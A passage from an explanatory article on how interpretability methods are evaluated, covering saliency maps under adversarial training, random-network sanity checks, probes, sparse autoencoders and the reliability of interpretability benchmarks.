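where L_class penalises wrong answers, L_map is the average squared difference between the new network's map of the altered photograph and the ordinary network's map of the clear one, and ω sets the importance of the maps. For versions that had to handle several levels of blur, they added a third term for predicting the level. In experiments with users, the new maps improved task performance, and people considered them more truthful and more helpful.

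Zhang and colleagues use "faithful" in their title in an unusual sense, to describe a map that resembles the map of the clear photograph. Under the usual definition, the map that marked the man may have been the faithful one, since it may have shown that the ordinary network relied on him when the fish was blurred. An engineer would want to know that, because the same network might label a photograph of a man in a similar pose "fish" even when it contains no fish.

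The retraining may have solved the real problem by making the network rely on the fish. The new networks also classified altered photographs more accurately, which is consistent with this. But the training objective directly rewards maps that look right, so the map could improve more than the network's reliance on the fish. Covering the man and the fish in turn, and recording how the score for "fish" changes, would help show how much the network relies on each. Users' ratings of truthfulness can't show this, because users judge the map by what they see in the photograph.

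### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training complicates the argument for distrusting attractive maps. It can make a gradient map look much better without any change to the saliency method. The map still shows the network's true derivatives, so its cleaner appearance reflects a real change in the network.

In symbols, adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the error L small under the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

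minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with each pixel of δ between −ε and ε.

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Bhusal and colleagues searched for the worst change by repeatedly moving the pixels slightly in the direction that increased the error.

A linear classifier shows why this can remove speckle. Suppose its score for "car" is a weighted sum of pixels. Ten pixels on the car have a weight of 1 each, and 1,000 pixels scattered over the background have weights of 0.3 or −0.3. The gradient map is a picture of these weights, so it shows a bright car surrounded by speckle. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can lower the score by

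0.1 × (10 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.3) = 31.

The background accounts for 30 of the 31 units. Adversarial training therefore tends strongly to shrink the background weights, even if they help slightly with ordinary pictures. If it reduces them to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the attacker can lower the score by only 2, and the speckle nearly disappears from the map.

Both maps in this example are correct. The speckle in the first map showed that its classifier depended on many weak cues and was easy to attack. A viewer who blamed the saliency method for the speckle would have missed this weakness. If the viewer then switched to a method that removed the speckle during the backward pass, the vulnerable classifier's map would look as clean as the robust one's.

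Real networks are not linear, and speckle in their maps can also come from derivatives that fluctuate from one picture to the next. Bhusal and colleagues offer a mathematical argument about this, using a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. Its gradient map is H′(w·x) w. If the picture changes from x to x′, the map changes by at most

C · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

where C is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of H. A less curved function with smaller weights therefore has a steadier map.

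This argument doesn't explain the speckle that bothers viewers. In a one-layer network, every gradient map is a multiple of the same list of weights w, so changing the picture can change the map's overall strength or sign but not its pattern. Rescaling the absolute values for display makes all the maps look identical unless the derivative is zero. Because speckle is a matter of pattern, the case for smoothing the maps of deeper networks depends on the experiments.

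In those experiments, students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the model's classification. The table shows their ratings, averaged over both image datasets, alongside measurements of the networks and gradient maps on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
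|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Faithfulness in a removal test (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Instability relative to the output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |

After adversarial training, the students' trust rose by about one point, while the error rate on unaltered pictures roughly doubled, from 9.1 to 19.5 per cent. Fashion MNIST showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 89.9 to 79.9 per cent. Someone worried about deliberate attacks would have good reason to prefer the adversarially trained networks, but the students did not see the networks' accuracy on either unaltered or attacked pictures. Their ratings measure how the maps affected their opinion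 of a classification, but not whether that opinion was right or whether they could have predicted the network's next answer.

Even the best maps scored only slightly above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the students were closer to neutral than to trusting the classifications.

The faithfulness scores improved much less clearly than the ratings. On Fashion MNIST, the gradient maps scored 0.22 on the removal test for the ordinary network, 0.21 after adversarial training and 0.23 with smoothing. These scores do not show a large improvement in faithfulness to match the large improvement in appearance, though a viewer might assume one.

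Bhusal and colleagues found mixed results on stability. When they added random noise to the pictures, the ordinary network's maps changed the most. But when they measured the change in a map relative to the change in the network's output, the ordinary network's gradient maps were the most stable on all three collections tested. A student who saw one map per picture could not have detected either kind of instability.

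Nielsen and colleagues were similarly cautious after testing other kinds of robust network. One was trained on pictures with added noise, and another was a Bayesian network, which represents each weight as a range of likely values. To test a map, they repeatedly added a faint copy of it to the picture and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell, counting a faster fall as greater faithfulness. The Bayesian networks did consistently well with the plain gradient, but they concluded that robust networks in general may not be easier to explain, even though their maps look more plausible.

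When their test is used to compare networks, a slower fall in accuracy could mean either a worse map or a more robust network. A robust network is designed to resist small changes to its input, so its accuracy may fall slowly even if the map correctly identifies the pixels that matter most.

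## Lessons for research taste in interpretability

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to choose problems and to decide which methods and results to trust before there is proof. In 2015, someone choosing between guided backpropagation and the gradient map had to rely on taste, because no decisive test existed. Most chose guided backpropagation, which produced the sharper picture. Judging a saliency map by its appearance is misleading, because the map has to match the network's computation, which the photograph doesn't show. The same habit is sensible in much of computer vision, where the photograph contains what is needed to judge the result. If a program outlines a dog, for example, anyone can check the outline against the dog.

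*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes the early years of saliency research as a time when "evaluations and comparisons prioritized visual aspects". It places this period in a three-stage pattern. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, a new kind of evaluation then casts doubt on it, and later evaluations contradict one another, so users cannot tell when the method works.

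The paper finds the same pattern in research on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word. Many researchers highlighted the words with the largest weights as an explanation of the model's answer. A 2019 study then found that very different weights often gave nearly the same answer, though other researchers soon disputed its tests. Since this case involved no images, a more useful lesson than distrusting pretty pictures is to find out what would have changed an attractive result before trusting it.

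### A working procedure

The lesson can be written as five steps:

1. **Name the task.** "Explain the network" is too vague for a method to fail at. "Find out whether the car classifier relies on the road" is specific enough.
2. **State what the output must depend on.** For most tasks this includes the learned weights, and often the class too.
3. **Destroy that dependence and see whether the output changes.** The researcher also has to confirm that the network's behaviour changed, since otherwise even a faithful map should stay the same.
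4. **Compare the method with a baseline that knows nothing of the model.** An edge detector, a fixed blob and random static are all cheap to make. Static passes the third step, because it changes every time, but it should do no better than chance at the task.
5. **Only then show the picture.** Showing it earlier invites confirmation bias.

### A chest X-ray classifier

In an invented example, an engineer trains a network to detect pneumonia on 1,000 scans from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats severe cases, and 800 of its scans show pneumonia, compared with only 100 of hospital B's. Each hospital marks the patient's left side with a small metal letter, and the two letters have different shapes. A network that ignored the lungs and predicted pneumonia whenever hospital A's letter appeared would be right on 800 scans from A and 900 from B, or 85 per cent of the total, but it would be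 useless at a third hospital.

The task is to find out before deployment whether the network relies on something outside the lungs. A saliency map suited to this task must differ, for the same scan, between a network that uses the letter and one that does not.

The engineer could randomise the weights, but she gets a closer comparison by training a second network on the same scans with the letters pasted on at random, so that they no longer indicate the hospital. To confirm that the two networks differ, she swaps the letters on 200 new scans. The first network changes its answer on 150 of them and the second on 4.

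She then makes maps of the original 200 scans with two saliency methods, one sharp and one coarse, and runs an edge detector on the same scans. For each result she records the share of the total score that falls in a box around the letter. The box covers 1 per cent of the scan.

| | Network that reads the letter | Network trained with shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp method | 4% | 4% |
| Coarse method | 30% | 2% |
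| Edge detector | 4% | 4% |

The sharp method was right about the first network by luck. It gives the letter four times its share of the area, and that network does use the letter. But the method gives the same figure for a network that doesn't use it, and so does the edge detector, because metal letters have crisp edges. Without the second column and the last row, this result would have looked like a discovery.

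A real method that produces sharp maps might do better than this. Yona and Greenfeld found that training can remove an irrelevant object from a guided backpropagation map, so the engineer has to run the comparison rather than rely on a method's reputation. If the coarse method passes, she can show a radiologist its maps for both networks side by side, in the same display settings.

Swapping the letters answered the question about the letter without any map, but an engineer can only swap a cue she already suspects. Maps are meant to reveal cues that nobody suspected, and the letter is a known case on which to test the method. Success with the letter makes success with other small objects more likely, but it is little evidence that the method would reveal a cue with no location, such as one hospital's scanner making every image slightly brighter.

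### Probes and the dead salmon

Since 2018, researchers have applied the third step to several newer methods by running them on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many of these results and compares them to a well-known embarrassment in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

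This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If an analysis checks 10,000 places in a dead fish and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond.

The paper's own experiments concern probes. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the activity inside a language model. If the probe is accurate, it is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out the property. The usual comparison is with guessing. The paper compares the trained model with B copies whose weights are random, and computes

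p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 copies match the trained model, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would not usually count as a significant difference.

The first test used 1,000 film-review sentences and BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words, since "the" is always an article, and random layers preserve it. Comparing the trained model with random copies therefore measures what training added, which is usually what people want to know.

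The third test shows that a trained model can pass. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's response to their names. Probes on the model's word representations alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. The figure fell to about 38 per cent after those representations passed through random layers, but probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on the random ones.

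The paper calls this kind of control a low bar. It recommends a workflow that resembles the five steps but also requires researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is and whether others fit equally well. For example, suppose two units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The network works through A" and "the network works through B" both predict the output perfectly when the other unit is switched off, and no comparison with a random network can show which is better. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 helps, because the output becomes 1, whereas the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

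### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The closest parallel to the sharp maps comes from sparse autoencoders, which are among the most popular tools for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activity x in one layer of a model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ + b,

where dⱼ is a direction, b is a constant, and most of the strengths zⱼ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. Because there are tens of thousands of features, they ask a language model to look at the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A readable description with a high score appeals to researchers much as a clean outline did.

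Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random model. One had Pythia's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that a repeated word produced a different input each time.

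They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose a word's representation is x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of directions and z has only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are active under the new dictionary WD, so an autoencoder can still find them. Random filters preserve the structure of a photograph in much the same way. However, real language models are not linear, and Heap and colleagues do not determine the cause.

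They did find a measure that separated the models. If a feature's activity is spread over words in proportions p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few words. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained model, because the noise control had it too. Only the trained models had features that responded to many words and were still easy to describe.

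Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They note that earlier researchers had told trained and random networks apart, using the same kind of score on a one-layer language model and other measures on models of chess games. Whether the two can be told apart evidently depends on the model and the data, as it did with saliency maps.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

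In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model trained. They reported that these partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the quality of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a named concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one fact in the model without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

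These figures are less damning than they look, because the strongest baseline can learn a good deal about the model. Its directions started out random, and training could move them as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. The baseline therefore does not meet the requirement of the fourth step.

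An autoencoder with directions fixed at random is a better control, although the rest of it still learns. It found concepts about as well as the fully trained version, with both scoring 0.70 at one setting. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 at editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. In another design, it accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85 per cent after full training. Learning the directions therefore hardly affects the score for finding concepts, but it improves the other two results.

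Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, so they could check how many of them an autoencoder recovered, which isn't possible in real networks. In the more realistic version of the data, four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Like Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, they describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate the method, not of the method itself.

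Researchers could also retrain the autoencoder and check whether a feature comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Features that almost always came back mattered much more to the model's predictions than features that almost never did. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones, so the unstable ones more often tracked mere spelling.

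A feature's reappearance across training runs is useful evidence that it isn't an accident of training, but a random-network control is still necessary, because an edge detector gives the same drawing every time, whatever the network has learned. A feature that doesn't reappear may still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the model's activity, but each run divided that region differently.

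### Reporting assumptions

Attribution researchers have begun to turn this lesson into reporting rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. It argues that every attribution method depends on choices its users rarely see. For example, some methods need a rule for what counts as an absent pixel, and integrated gradients needs a baseline image. The survey links these choices to common problems, including failed sanity checks.

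The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Stating each method's assumptions can help readers understand some of that disagreement. For example, two maps with different baselines compare the input with different references, so a reader who knows the baselines will not expect the maps to match.

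Disclosing how a saliency map was made does not replace testing it. A researcher could state the guided backpropagation rule precisely, name the network and the logit, and still publish a map that mostly reproduces the photograph. Readers would know how the researcher made the map, but not whether they could use it to answer the question at hand.

The field has partly learned the lesson. People who evaluate interpretability methods are now familiar with random-network controls, but the results keep surprising them, which suggests that those who design the methods do not yet run such controls routinely.

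### What looking is good for

Visual inspection still has a place in exploratory research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such research from the paper's demands because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. The deconvnet pictures that led Zeiler and Fergus to a more accurate network were worth following up whether or not every detail was faithful.

Looking also catches gross errors, such as the faulty Guided Grad-CAM maps that a reviewer spotted in the 2018 draft. Heap and colleagues print examples from their random models, including one with the description "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The three texts below it contain "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the active token in each is "Stark". Anyone who reads these texts can see that the description is nonsense, but an average over 100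 features doesn't show this.

Numerical scores can also be bad targets. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. One of them measures the removal of spurious correlations. The test takes a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, deletes the features most closely tied to gender, and records how much of the bias disappears. When 500 features were deleted, this score and a related one called targeted probe perturbation both fell as the autoencoder trained. A researcher who trusted either score would conclude that training makes autoencoders worse.

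Some scores are also very noisy. Chanin ran targeted probe perturbation five times on one autoencoder, deleting 50 features each time. The scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. By Chanin's calculation, single scores for two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful, which is almost as large as the average.

The score for automatic descriptions was far steadier, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But this kind of score barely differed between trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model, so a measure can be consistent and still miss what training added.

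A doubtful score, like a doubtful picture, can be tested on cases where the right answer is known. Chanin built artificial data with known features, trained 35 autoencoders on it, and added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one. On this data, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores for removing spurious correlations when the test deleted many features.
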